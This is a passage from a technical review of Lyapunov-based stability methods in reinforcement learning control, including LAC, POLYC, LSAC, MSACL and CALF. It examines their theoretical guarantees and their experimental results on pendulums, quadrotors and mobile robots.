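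The verified pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the swing-up benchmark. Its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque from gravity, so it can lift the pendulum directly. Its controller has four layers of eight units. Verifying this system therefore provides no evidence that the solver could handle the swing-up policies.

### Discounted and finite-horizon critics

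For LAC's discounted critic, the Bellman equation shows how demanding the averaged constraint is. If the critic equals J exactly and all data come from the present policy, the constraint becomes

(1 − γ) × mean of J(s′) ≤ (1 − α₃) × mean of c(s).

With γ = 0.995 and α₃ = 0.1, the constraint allows the mean future cost J(s′) to be up to 180 times the mean present cost. A constant cost would give a ratio of 200, so the constraint mainly requires costs to decline somewhat over time. With α₃ = 1, it fails unless all future costs are zero. Even when the constraint holds on average, J may rise at individual states that precede large costs.

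A multi-step condition could tolerate such rises, but it needs M consecutive states generated by the current policy. In a stored sequence, one action from an older policy can change every later state. *MSACL* (2025) trains a Lyapunov network on stored sequences, treats the mismatch between old and new policies as a major challenge, and weights the steps to balance bias against variance.

Finite-horizon targets avoid the discounting term. As with LAC's five-step critic, an exact undiscounted sum of the costs from step t to step t + N falls at every state if the cost is always lower N + 1 steps later. This requirement on the cost is the multi-step condition with V = c, M = N + 1 and all the weight on the last step. If the cost is also continuous and positive everywhere except at the target, Long and colleagues' theorem then gives asymptotic stability.

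The horizon must extend past any temporary rise in cost. For the costs 1, 1, 100 and 0, the sum of the next two costs rises from 2 to 101 after one step, whereas the sum of the next three falls from 102 to 101. In a swing-up task, the pendulum may swing away from the target for more than six steps, and even an exact critic with LAC's N = 5 would then rise at some states of a successful trajectory.

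A short horizon can also make the optimal policy unstable, just as a low discount factor can. Suppose a controller for x′ = 2x + u minimises the undiscounted sum of the next few costs, applies the first action and then plans again. If it counts only the present cost, it chooses u = 0 and the state doubles at each step. With two costs the state stays constant, and with three it halves at each step. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020) treat both effects together for nonlinear systems in *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control*. They construct a Lyapunov function for the closed loop and prove a semiglobal form of stability that depends on both the discount factor and the horizon length.

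## Critics trained to remove violations at sampled states

The value of a critic that predicts future cost can rise along a successful trajectory. Chang and Gao's method, POLYC, avoids this by keeping an ordinary critic for the reward and training a separate Lyapunov critic directly on the Lyapunov conditions. Later methods, including LSAC and MSACL, adapt this idea to stored data and to longer sequences of states. All of these methods enforce the conditions only at sampled states, so a proof of stability also needs an argument about the states between the samples.

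### The Lyapunov risk

POLYC's critic L is a general neural network with random initial weights. Its form does not rule out negative values, as LAC's sum of squares does, and the reward plays no part in its training. Instead, training minimises the Lyapunov risk,

mean of [max(−L(s), 0) + max(d(s), 0)] + L(0)²,

where the mean is over sampled states and d(s) is the rate at which L changes as the system moves through s. The first term penalises negative values of L, the second penalises increases, and the last penalises a nonzero value at the target.

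An earlier version of this loss computed d(s) from the equations of motion. POLYC has no equations, so it uses the finite difference

d(s) = (L(s′) − L(s))/Δt,

where Δt is the time between s and s′. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that such estimates can be noisy and biased.

The decrease term is a hinge that equals the size of the violation where L rises and zero where L falls. Unlike in LAC's average, decreases at some states therefore cannot cancel increases at others. The earlier loop satisfies LAC's constraint but diverges when |s| is at least 0.9. With Δt = 1, the hinge averages 0.04 on this loop, all of it from the diverging states. The penalty remains until L or the policy changes at those states.

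The hinge is less suitable when transitions are random. The earlier loop s′ = (0.5 + w)s is mean-square stable when w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, but s² still rises on about 16 per cent of steps, and the hinge penalises each rise. POLYC's policy chooses actions partly at random during training, so its data can contain such rises even if the system is deterministic.

Chang and Gao note that a true Lyapunov function has zero risk on any sample. But a function with zero risk on a sample is not necessarily a Lyapunov function, because it may violate the conditions at states outside the sample. A function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk, but it gives no information about the system. The size of the risk is also hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of L. Dividing L by 1,000 divides the first two terms of the risk by 1,000, although L still rises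 at the same states.

The critics that Chang and Gao plot increase away from the target, so they did not collapse to zero. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) trains a pair of Lyapunov networks with a similar loss. When Wang and colleagues tested this method, however, its Lyapunov function quickly came close to zero and gave the policy little guidance.

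POLYC updates its policy with PPO, which weights each action by its advantage A. The advantage estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average choice in that state. Chang and Gao replace it with

(1 − β)A + β min(0, −d(s)),

where β is between zero and one. If L rises after an action, the second term lowers the action's advantage and the policy becomes less likely to choose it. If L falls, the second term is zero, so a steeper fall earns no extra credit.

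The critic has to describe the closed loop under the current policy, so POLYC learns from trajectories generated by that policy. This avoids the transitions from earlier policies that a replay buffer would contain, but Chang and Gao acknowledge that it uses data less efficiently.

### How large a violation the theory permits

Chang and Gao cannot certify a true Lyapunov function, so they rely on a theorem from *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018). The theorem allows L to rise in small regions of the state space.

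The theorem is about continuous time. It considers a region between two level sets, containing the states where L is at least c₁ and at most c₂. A state in this region is bad if L does not fall fast enough there, meaning that d(s) ≥ −aL(s) for a chosen decay rate a > 0. L may still be falling at a bad state, only too slowly. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The region is closed and bounded, and the dynamics and the gradient of L are Lipschitz continuous.
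- The region contains no equilibrium.
- L never rises faster than some rate b, which is smaller than ac₁.

Under these assumptions, there is a positive volume threshold for connected patches of bad states. If every patch is below the threshold, a trajectory that starts with L slightly below c₂ never goes above c₂. Along the trajectory, L eventually reaches a value slightly above c₁ and stays at or below that value. This result depends on the volume of the largest patch, not on the number of patches.

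The proof relies on the fact that d(s) cannot change abruptly, so if L rises at one state, then throughout a small ball around that state L either rises or falls too slowly. A trajectory that passes through a patch is therefore surrounded by a tube of such states. The tube has to fit inside the patch, so a small patch only has room for a short tube. Because the region contains no equilibrium, the state moves at some minimum speed and soon leaves. L may rise for part of the crossing, but d(s) takes time to climb from a clearly negative value and to return to one, so L falls overall.

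Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-dimensional system whose state spirals towards the origin, and they take L to be the squared distance from the origin. They alter the motion in a disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.8 from the origin, so that the state moves slightly outwards near the disc's centre. The table lists what they need to apply the theorem.

| Quantity | Value in the example | What determines it |
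|---|---|---|
| Decay rate a | 2 | Choice |
| Values c₁ and c₂ | 0.49 and 1 | Choice |
| Fastest rise of L, b | 0.0128 | L and the dynamics |
| Lowest and highest speed of the state | 1.4 and 2.24 | The dynamics |
| Lipschitz constant of the dynamics | 90.8 | The dynamics |
| Largest gradient of L | 2 | L |
| Lipschitz constant of the gradient | 2 | L |
| Area limit for one patch | 0.000386 | All of the above |

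The disc has an area of 0.000314, which is below the theorem's limit, so the theorem applies. It shows that trajectories from almost the whole region come within about 0.71 of the origin. The limit is the area of a disc of radius 0.011, or 0.024 per cent of the region, and Liu and colleagues describe it as rather conservative. Away from the region's edges, the Lipschitz bounds alone imply that L cannot rise anywhere if each patch is smaller than about 0.00009 in area. The theorem therefore permits an area about four times as large.

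The theorem does not cover behaviour where L is below c₁. To prove convergence to the target itself, Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to smaller and smaller regions around the target. The permitted volume of violations shrinks towards zero with these regions, so L can have almost none close to the target.

### What POLYC left unchecked

Chang and Gao propose to find the bad states with a grid. They would choose the spacing from the Lipschitz constant of d(s), evaluate the finite difference at the centre of each cell, and mark the cells that violate the condition. However, their paper does not report the Lipschitz constant, the grid spacing, the volume limit, or the values of a, c₁ and c₂, so readers cannot tell whether the marked cells form patches small enough for the theorem.

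Several of the constants depend on the dynamics, which POLYC treats as unknown. Estimating them from samples does not solve this, because the steepest slope in a sample can only underestimate the true Lipschitz constant.

The paper's restatement of the theorem also omits the assumption that the region contains no other equilibrium. For instance, a controller might hold a pendulum at a tilt where the motor torque balances gravity. A trajectory starting there would never approach the target, and L would stay constant along it. The formula of Liu and colleagues is correct in this case, because the lowest speed in the region would be zero, which makes the permitted volume zero too. Someone who only counts violations could mistake the equilibrium for a harmless isolated point.

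The finite difference introduces another error, since it averages the rate of change over a time step. In the spiral example, the constants allow an error of up to about 2.1 for a step of 0.01. At the inner edge of the region, the theorem only requires L to fall at a rate of 0.98. A finite difference could therefore miss a violation there unless the time step were shorter or the error bound tighter.

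The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 10 cells per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 100 cells, while Chang and Gao's quadrotor, with 12, needs 10¹². At a million cells per second, checking them all once would take about 12 days. Halving the cell width would multiply the time by 4,096, to about 130 years. Each check also requires starting the system from the centre of the cell, which is easy in a simulator but not with a physical quadrotor.

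Even this grid would be coarse. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the corners of a cell are 0.35 from its centre, so a decrease at the centre guarantees a decrease throughout the cell only if it is large enough to outweigh any change over that distance. As dimensions are added, the permitted volume of violations shrinks even faster than the cells. With the constants of the spiral example in 12 dimensions, the permitted patch would fill less than 10⁻³⁰ of the region, so a single violating cell, which fills about 10⁻¹², would be far too large.

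Random sampling, which Liu and colleagues suggest as another way to bound the bad volume, has the same difficulty. In the two-dimensional example, finding no bad states among about 12,400 random ones would give 95 per cent confidence that bad states fill less than 0.024 per cent of the region. The 12-dimensional version would need a sample of more than 10³⁰ states.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) sets out conditions under which an estimated decrease can certify stability. The policy and the Lyapunov function must stay fixed, and the required decrease must hold throughout a closed and bounded region. The certificate also includes bounds on the errors in the estimated decrease and in the policy's estimated input. POLYC provides no comparable bound on the error in d(s).

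### Results with POLYC

Chang and Gao mapped the violations of four Lyapunov candidates for an inverted pendulum, using evenly spaced angles and speeds:

- POLYC's own critic violated the condition in only a few cells near the centre of the sublevel set they selected.
- LAC's critic satisfied it over more of the state space but had more violations near the target.
- A candidate fitted to an ordinary PPO policy had many more violations, and they found no region where the theorem might apply.
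- A quadratic function from a linear model of the pendulum also failed, although they paired it with the same POLYC controller as in the first map.

The last map shows that violations can come from a poor choice of L and do not prove that the controller is unstable. Similarly, the LAC controller stabilised the pendulum in every sampled trajectory despite its critic's violations. In those trajectories, POLYC and LAC brought the pendulum upright without letting it fall, while SAC and PPO let it swing down first.

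On the quadrotor, where the controller sets the speeds of four rotors, POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path and LAC failed to learn a working controller. Chang and Gao say that the Almost Lyapunov conditions can be validated within a level set they plot, but a plot can show only two or three of the 12 dimensions at once. The successful flight is evidence about the controller only on that path, which doesn't cover the whole level set.

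In the driving task, a car must follow a path at a target speed. All the methods worked on the training path, and POLYC also followed an unseen path well. Chang and Gao attribute this to the region of attraction around the path, which they say LAC's critic lacks. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the controllers were also trained differently. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* notes that certificates of this kind can generalise poorly beyond the training distribution.

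A separate Lyapunov critic is particularly useful when the reward does not measure stability. In the simulated Walker and Hopper tasks, the reward is for running fast, while POLYC's Lyapunov critic concerns only the joint angles that keep the body upright. LAC is unsuitable for these tasks because its critic requires a cost that measures distance from a target. Over five training runs, POLYC typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC, and it kept better posture than either.

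### LSAC and old transitions

POLYC's need for fresh data led Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, to develop a version that can use a replay buffer. Their Lyapunov soft actor-critic (LSAC) adds a Lyapunov critic L(s, a) to SAC. The critic depends on the action as well as the state, and its rate of change is

d(s, a) = [L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)]/Δt,

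where π(s′) is the action that the present policy would choose at s′. The stored s′ is a valid result of the stored action a, whichever policy chose that action. The present policy matters only from s′ onwards.

A bad action in the buffer therefore does not have to count as a violation. Suppose an old policy pushed the pendulum away from upright, but the current policy would recover from the resulting state. The critic can then assign a high value to the old action and a lower value to the recovery.

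For the current closed loop, however, the decrease has to hold at the action the policy now chooses. The buffer may contain few similar actions at some states, and whether the decrease holds there depends on how well the critic generalises. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that they did not analyse the effect of bias from old data.

LSAC also requires L to fall at a minimum rate μ. In the Lyapunov risk, the decrease term becomes max(d(s, a) + μ, 0), and the actor's loss contains the same term multiplied by a weight. This gives L a definite scale. A critic that is zero everywhere no longer has zero loss, because each sampled transition adds a penalty of μ.

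But L cannot keep decreasing at a fixed rate all the way to the target. If L(s, a) is less than μΔt, the next value would have to be negative, which the first term of the loss penalises. A loop that converges gradually, such as s′ = 0.5s, takes infinitely many steps to approach zero, and no finite starting value of L can fall by at least μΔt on every step without becoming negative. For such a loop, the requirement can hold only outside some neighbourhood of the target.

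Gill and Constantiescu recognise that this loss cannot reach zero because of the target state. They suggest training with μ and then checking stability using the loss without μ. Later in the paper, however, they contradict themselves by treating convergence of the training loss to zero as a certificate that a Lyapunov function has been found.

The loss without μ can reach zero, but on a finite buffer a zero loss shows only that the stored transitions contain no violations. The paper's plot of the training loss is normalised, so it does not show the loss's actual value. The paper states that the method "currently lacks theoretical support", although its abstract describes the critic as providing a stability certificate.

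Gill and Constantiescu compared LSAC with SAC, LAC, POLYC and PPO on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly from some starting states. Over 10 training runs of 100,000 steps each, LSAC reached the highest reward and converged in the fewest steps. In a sample trajectory after training, LSAC settled closest to upright. POLYC also came close but with more jitter, while SAC and LAC were steady but further away. The comparison of training speed is more reliable than the comparison of final accuracy because it uses 10 runs rather than a single trajectory.

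Gill and Constantiescu also combined their critic with PPO, as LPPO, to control a quadrotor. LPPO reached about the same maximum reward as POLYC but learned faster, and PPO's maximum was slightly lower. In the plotted flights, LPPO followed the reference path most accurately. They tuned μ and the weight of the Lyapunov term by hand and did not test how sensitive the results are to these choices.

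### Two maps of LAC's violations

In their pendulum experiment, Chang and Gao found that LAC's critic satisfied the condition over more of the state space than POLYC's critic did. But Gill and Constantiescu, in their own pendulum experiment, found many violations for both LAC and POLYC, and very few for LSAC.

Chang and Gao's map uses evenly spaced points, while Gill and Constantiescu's marks violations along simulated trajectories. A successful trajectory spends most of its time near the target, where Chang and Gao's map also showed most of LAC's violations. Suppose the sampled square extends from −1 to 1 on each axis, and L rises only within 0.1 of the target. A uniform grid would then show violations at about 0.8 per cent of its points, compared with 90 per cent for a trajectory that spends 180 of its 200 steps in that disc.

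The criteria also differ, but in the opposite direction. Chang and Gao require L to fall at a rate proportional to its value, whereas Gill and Constantiescu mark a state as a violation only if L rises. Chang and Gao's stricter criterion would by itself produce more violations in their map. Each pair also trained its own networks, so differences in training may have contributed. The maps are therefore compatible, but neither bounds the error at states between its points.

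Gill and Constantiescu suggest that LSAC would have the largest region of attraction if the Almost Lyapunov conditions were validated. A map made along trajectories is poor evidence that these conditions hold, because it omits states the trajectories don't visit. They also describe the theorem as permitting a few bounded violations near the target, but it permits small patches of violations anywhere between its two level sets and does not cover the states nearest the target.

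### ALAC and MSACL

The adaptive Lyapunov actor-critic (ALAC) of Wang and colleagues keeps LAC's discounted critic. Its averaged constraint amounts to (1 − kλ) × mean of L(s′) ≤ (1 − k) × mean of L(s). The algorithm sets k and λ from the Lagrange multiplier, so the constraint tightens as the multiplier falls. With a multiplier of 1, the mean of L must not rise. At 0.5 it must fall by a third, at 0.1 by 89 per cent, and at 0 the mean of L(s′) must be zero. The theorem applies the condition to the stationary distribution, but the algorithm evaluates it on batches from a replay buffer, where increases and decreases can still cancel. The tests measure violations along episodes against each method's own constraint, so the scores do not show which method's critic rises least often. ALAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten simulated tasks. LAC with the larger α₃ came within 1 per cent of ALAC's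 cost on two of them, but its cost was more than twice ALAC's on a task with a two-armed space robot.

MSACL uses a hinge like POLYC's but applies it to sequences of states. By default, L must fall by at least 15 per cent per step, so after k steps it can be at most 0.85ᵏ times its starting value. Other hinge terms keep L between one and two times the squared distance from the target, which prevents it from collapsing to zero. If these conditions held at every state, the loop would be exponentially stable. The program checks them on stored sequences and gives less weight to those that are unlikely under the present policy. It also labels each later state as positive or negative, depending on whether its distance from the target is within the bound that the conditions imply. This bound allows a state to be 30 per cent further away after one step, but after 19 steps its distance must have fallen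 by 70 per cent. For negative states the program reverses the hinge and penalises L if it does fall at the required rate. This discourages the critic from indicating convergence where the data show none. The stability loss can therefore be zero on data from trajectories that diverge, so zero loss does not certify stability. *MSACL* acknowledges that the method "lacks formal theoretical guarantees".

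### Conflicting results on quadrotors

The published comparisons also disagree about which methods control a quadrotor well.

| Study | POLYC | LAC |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Gao | Follows a horizontal path | Fails to learn a working controller |
| Gill and Constantiescu | Follows the path accurately until near the end | Not tested |
| *MSACL* | Never comes within 0.2 of the reference in 100 trials | Comes within 0.2 in all 100 trials, but never within 0.1 |

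LAC's result in the last row is only a partial success, because it took about 470 steps to come within 0.2 of the reference and then stayed there for only about 20 steps. MSACL came within 0.01 of the reference in all 100 trials. The figures for each method come from the best of five trained policies, so they do not measure how often training succeeds.

The tasks differ. Chang and Gao's controller sets the speeds of the four rotors, while Gill and Constantiescu's sets the total thrust and the rates of rotation, which they chose partly because it performs better. Gill and Constantiescu left LAC out of their quadrotor test because it had failed in the earlier study. The data available for training may also matter, since POLYC cannot reuse old transitions. LAC had a lower mean cost than POLYC on eight of the ten tasks used by Wang and colleagues, none of which involves a quadrotor.

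MSACL's results on the quadrotor depended strongly on the length of the stored sequences. With sequences of five states, no trial came within 0.2 of the reference. With 10 states all trials came within 0.05, and with 15 or 20 all came within 0.01. On a ducted-fan task, however, increasing the length from 10 to 20 reduced the success rate from 100 to 95 per cent. *MSACL* also tests a length of one, but this cannot show how well a one-step decrease condition would work, because the Lyapunov terms compare a state with later states in the same sequence and a sequence of one has no later state.

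## Enforcing the decrease step by step while the controller runs

LAC, POLYC and their successors train on recorded transitions, so the controller may run in states that the records don't contain. Pavel Osinenko and colleagues instead check the decrease condition during operation, at each state the system reaches, an approach they call critic as Lyapunov function (CALF). Besides a critic, the early versions of CALF require a known Lyapunov function, the 2024 version requires a known stabilising controller, and a version from October 2026 requires a known model.

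### Why the visited states can be enough

Suppose every step of a run satisfies L(sₜ₊₁) ≤ L(sₜ) − w(sₜ), where w is continuous and positive everywhere except at the target. Adding these inequalities gives w(s₀) + w(s₁) + … ≤ L(s₀), so w(sₜ) tends to zero. If L also confines the run to a bounded region, the state converges to the target. The inequality has to hold only at the states the run visits, so L may rise elsewhere.

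A replay buffer cannot support this argument because it does not yet contain the next states of the current run. For example, in the loop s′ = s³, data from between −0.9 and 0.9 do not show L rising, but a check during a run that starts at 1.1 detects a rise at the first step.

To correct a violation as well as detect it, the controller needs either a model, so that it can reject an action before applying it, or a fallback that can recover afterwards. The check covers only the current run, so each new run needs its own check.

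### Precursors with a known Lyapunov function

Under the optimal policy, the undiscounted value function falls at every state with positive cost, but even a well-trained critic may need a check if the controller adds another term to that policy. In *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021) examined an earlier stability proof that used the value function together with an extra control term, meant to absorb approximation errors. In their two-variable example, this term makes the value function rise at some states even though the actor has learned the optimal policy exactly. A rise alone does not prove instability, but if the extra term has a gain of 2.5, the closed loop also has equilibria at distances of 0.5 and 2 from the target, and a run that starts at either one never reaches the target.

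Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, made the decrease a constraint on the controller. At each sampling instant, their method chooses the action and the critic's weights together. A model predicts the next state, and the critic's value there must be a set amount lower than its current value. Another constraint keeps the critic from falling below a known control Lyapunov function at the predicted state. The critic's form lets it reproduce this function, so the constraints always have a solution until the state is close to the target.

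The error in the model's one-step prediction is proportional to the square of the sampling interval, while the required decrease is proportional to the interval, so the decrease exceeds the error when the interval is short enough. According to the theorem, the state then comes within any chosen distance of the target and stays there, including between sampling instants.

In *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko (2022) extended the analysis to bounded noise and tested the method on a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot. The robot drove to 16 parking positions under each of five cost functions, and CALF had lower costs than a standard parking controller under all five. They also tested a variant that needs a stabilising controller but not its Lyapunov function. Its average cost was 88, compared with 252 for the parking controller alone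 and 152 for learning without constraints or stabilising actions.

### The 2024 agent

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, developed this variant into an agent that needs no model. Its critic Q(s, a) estimates future cost, and its fallback is a controller already known to bring the system to a goal set around the target. The agent stores the critic weights, state and action from the last accepted update, along with the critic's value Q† for them. At each step it does the following:

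1. It observes the new state s and finds the action a with the lowest critic value under the stored weights.
2. It looks for new weights that fit the recorded costs, subject to two constraints. The new value Q(s, a) must be at most Q† − ν, where ν is a fixed positive number, and it must lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the target, such as C₁‖s‖² and C₂‖s‖².
3. If it finds such weights, it accepts the update, stores the new weights, state and action, and applies a.
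4. If it finds none, it keeps the stored values and applies the fallback's action.

The first constraint compares the new weights at the new state with the old weights at the old state, so the critic's value can fall because the weights have changed, even if the system has moved away from the target. Only the lower bound C₁‖s‖² limits this.

The critic also need not be a Lyapunov function on any region. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) lists a critic of the form w₁x + w₂y + w₃ϑ for its robot experiments, where x and y are the robot's position and ϑ is its heading. With fixed weights, this function has opposite signs at s and −s, so it cannot be positive at both. The agent can still satisfy the constraints because it checks them only at the current state and can change the weights at the next one.

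### What the fallback contributes

The main theorem of the 2024 paper states that if the fallback brings the system to the goal set from every starting state, then so does the agent. The proof bounds the number of accepted updates. Each one lowers Q† by at least ν, and Q† cannot be negative, so there can be at most Q₀†/ν of them, where Q₀† is the initial value. After the last one, only the fallback acts, and it brings the system to the goal set from whatever state the learned actions have left it in.

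Convergence therefore comes entirely from the fallback. In this part of the proof, the critic only limits the number of learned actions. A counter that allowed 1,000 learned actions and then switched permanently to the fallback would give the same result. The critic's bounds matter for a second part of the theorem, which limits how far the system can stray, but this limit can be loose. If the listed coefficients of 0.1 and 1,000 multiply the squared distance, the system may be 100 times as far from the target at an accepted update as it was at the start.

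The paper also calls Q† a multi-step Lyapunov function, meaning one that falls at least once within some fixed number of steps. But Q† stays constant after the last accepted update, while the fallback is still bringing the system to the goal, so it cannot certify that part of the run.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal within an episode. The smallest required decrease listed for the robot is 10⁻⁶, and the critic's initial value is at least 0.2. The limit on accepted updates would then be at least 200,000, but an episode has at most 500 steps.

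### Tests with the mobile robot

In both 2024 studies, a wheeled robot had to drive about 1.4 metres to the target. A patch near the direct route limited its speed to 1 centimetre per second. The fallback ignored this patch, so a learning agent could reduce the cost by driving around it.

Osinenko and colleagues report that, in simulations with 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target and had a lower cost than the fallback. They also compared it with model-predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly uses a model to optimise a sequence of actions and applies the first one. CALF outperformed MPC with a 10-step horizon, but MPC with a 15-step horizon had the lowest cost of all.

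Yaremenko and colleagues compared CALF with PPO and with SARSA-m, a version of CALF without the fallback. Over 20 seeds, CALF reached the goal in every episode, SARSA-m in about half and PPO in at most 30 per cent. The comparison with SARSA-m tests the fallback fairly directly, and the fallback seems to account for much of CALF's reliability. PPO trained for only about 40 episodes, which is very few for that method.

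CALF achieved a lower cost than the fallback, which is better evidence that learning helped, but the plotted learning curves show medians over only the best quarter of episodes. The physical TurtleBot3 runs reproduced each method's best episode, so they show that the learned routes work on a real robot but not how often training succeeds.

### Choosing between a trained policy and a fallback

A later version, CALF-Wrapper, uses an already trained policy and critic and does not train them further during operation. The critic here estimates future reward, so higher values are better. The trained policy acts when the critic's value exceeds the best value recorded so far by at least ν. When it doesn't, the trained policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise the fallback acts. This resembles the older Simplex architecture, which switches to a certified backup controller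 when a monitor predicts a loss of safety.

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025) state in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* that the algorithm "will eventually use only the fallback policy". The proof requires the critic's output to have an upper limit but does not require the critic to be accurate, so a critic with random weights and a clipped output would also satisfy the theorem.

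The theorem allows the fallback to fail with probability up to ε from each start, but this allowance has no effect if the fallback's choice depends only on the present state. A failing run would still have at least a 1 − ε chance of success from every state it reached, yet by Lévy's zero-one law that chance would have to tend to zero. The assumption therefore requires the fallback to succeed with probability one from every state, which rules out a controller that works from only 95 per cent of starts.

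In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) tested the wrapper with saved policies that had earned low, intermediate and high returns on their own. For the weakest and best of these policies, the table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in the goal set. On average, the trained policy gets at least 10 per cent of the steps in the "guarded" setting and at least 70 per cent in the "high" setting, if we ignore the rule that the fallback takes over at the goal.

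| Task | Trained policy | Policy alone | Guarded | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Weakest | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Pendulum | Best | 77 | 100 | 92 |
| Cart and pole swing-up | Weakest | 8 | 100 | 77 |
| Cart and pole swing-up | Best | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Underwater vehicle | Weakest | 5 | 100 | 18 |
| Underwater vehicle | Best | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fallback alone always reached the goal, and in the guarded setting it supplied 83 to 90 per cent of the actions in these tasks. The theorem also applies to the high setting, but it concerns only runs that never end. At the end of a 1,000-step episode, the high setting still has a 47 per cent probability of selecting the trained policy at random.

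The wrapper can outperform both the policy and the fallback it combines. With the best pendulum policy, the guarded setting had a mean return of −203, compared with −341 for the policy alone and −373 for the fallback. However, the guarantee does not cover performance. With the weakest underwater policy, the guarded setting always reached the goal, but its return was −1,889, far below the fallback's −660.

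### A known model instead of a fallback

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, removes the fallback but requires the system's equations of motion. The critic V(x, θ) depends on the state x and on parameters θ, which change during the run. Its rate of change has two parts:

V̇ = ∇ₓV · ẋ + ∇_θV · θ̇.

The first part comes from the motion of the state and can be computed from the model. The second comes from the motion of the parameters θ, which the program can set. If the state's motion would raise V, a suitable change in θ may offset the increase.

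At each instant, the program starts from a preferred parameter velocity and selects the closest velocity v that satisfies two conditions:

- V falls at least at a required rate w(x), so V̇ ≤ −w(x).
- θ + τv lies in the permitted parameter set, where the time constant τ limits how fast θ can change.

This selection, called a projection, has to impose both conditions together, because enforcing one can violate the other. Suppose the decrease requires v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1 and neither parameter may fall any further. The velocity (−1, 2) meets only the first condition. Replacing its negative component with zero gives (0, 2), which meets the second but violates the first.

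The stability theorem assumes that, for every permitted θ, V lies between two increasing functions of the distance from the target. It also assumes that the combined equations have a solution and that the two conditions remain feasible throughout a closed and bounded sublevel set of V. Under these assumptions, the state converges to the target from every starting point in that set, although the parameters need not converge. As in the step-by-step argument, V cannot fall below zero, so the integral of w(x) over the run is finite and w(x) tends to zero.

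The hardest assumption to justify is that the conditions stay feasible throughout the run. A simple test shows whether a suitable velocity exists at the current state and parameters, but not whether one will exist later.

### A counterexample to automatic feasibility

Osinenko's example is the system ẋ = x + u, with V = θx² and θ between 0.1 and 1. The controller applies u = −∂V/∂x = −2θx, so the closed loop is ẋ = (1 − 2θ)x and

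V̇ = 2θ(1 − 2θ)x² + θ̇x².

| θ, held fixed | Growth rate of x | V̇ divided by x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

If θ stays at 0.75, V is an ordinary Lyapunov function and the state converges from every initial state. But at θ = 0.1, θ cannot decrease further, so θ̇ is at least zero and V̇ is at least 0.16x², which means that no permitted parameter velocity makes V decrease.

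The constraint can itself drive θ to a value where no permitted velocity remains. When θ is between 0.1 and 0.5, the program can lower V only by lowering θ, which also weakens the control action. Starting from θ = 0.4, it runs out of permitted velocities within 1.4 time units. If V stays constant while θ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, x² must quadruple, so the distance from the target doubles.

So a critic that can represent a good Lyapunov function is not enough. The earlier methods avoided the problem by using a known Lyapunov function to construct a feasible choice, or a fallback when no feasible choice existed.

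### The cart-pole tests

Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with a maximum force of 12 newtons. The controller had to swing the pole up and balance it without switching to a separate balancing controller. The critic had 101 adjustable parameters and included a quadratic term from a standard linear design for the upright position.

A digital controller holds its force constant between updates, so V may be falling at the start of an interval and still be higher by the end. The sampled version therefore also predicts the state at the end of each 2-millisecond interval and requires V to be lower then than at the start. If the predictions are exact and the conditions remain feasible, the states at the sampling instants converge. Convergence between those instants needs a separate bound on how far the state can move during an interval.

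After fixing the controller's settings, Osinenko ran it from 600 random starts in two sets of 300. Of these, 400 covered all pole angles and a range of positions and speeds, and in the other 200 the pole was close to hanging down. In every run, the pole settled upright and V passed the numerical decrease checks. A continuous-time version also passed from the same 400 broad starts.

Osinenko compared CALF with nonlinear MPC on 100 of the starts near the hanging position. Both methods settled every time. The processor times in the table come from a separate benchmark on six starts.

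| Measure | CALF | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Median settling time | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Median peak cart displacement | 6.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Median processor time per simulated second | 0.23 s | 0.38 s |

CALF used less processor time but controlled the system less well. The simulated track had no ends, so the 6-metre excursions did not count as failures. The simulation also omitted computation delays, although CALF's slowest update after start-up took 4.9 milliseconds, more than twice its sampling interval.

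A variant with a 4-millisecond interval and a different penalty on control changes passed all 20 development tests. In the next set of 300 starts, one sampled run violated the decrease condition by a large margin, although the pole still settled. One of the 200 continuous runs lost feasibility. The change in penalty also altered the control law, so the failures do not show the effect of the longer interval alone.

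Osinenko treats the successful runs as numerical evidence, not proof for a region. If the 600 starts can be treated as independent draws from a fixed mixture, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.5 per cent of starts from that mixture fail.

A separate calculation in exact arithmetic proves that the conditions remain feasible close to the upright position. The proof covers only states within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the target in the paper's units, so the cart has to be within 30 nanometres of its goal. The proof applies to the ideal controller, not to its floating-point implementation.

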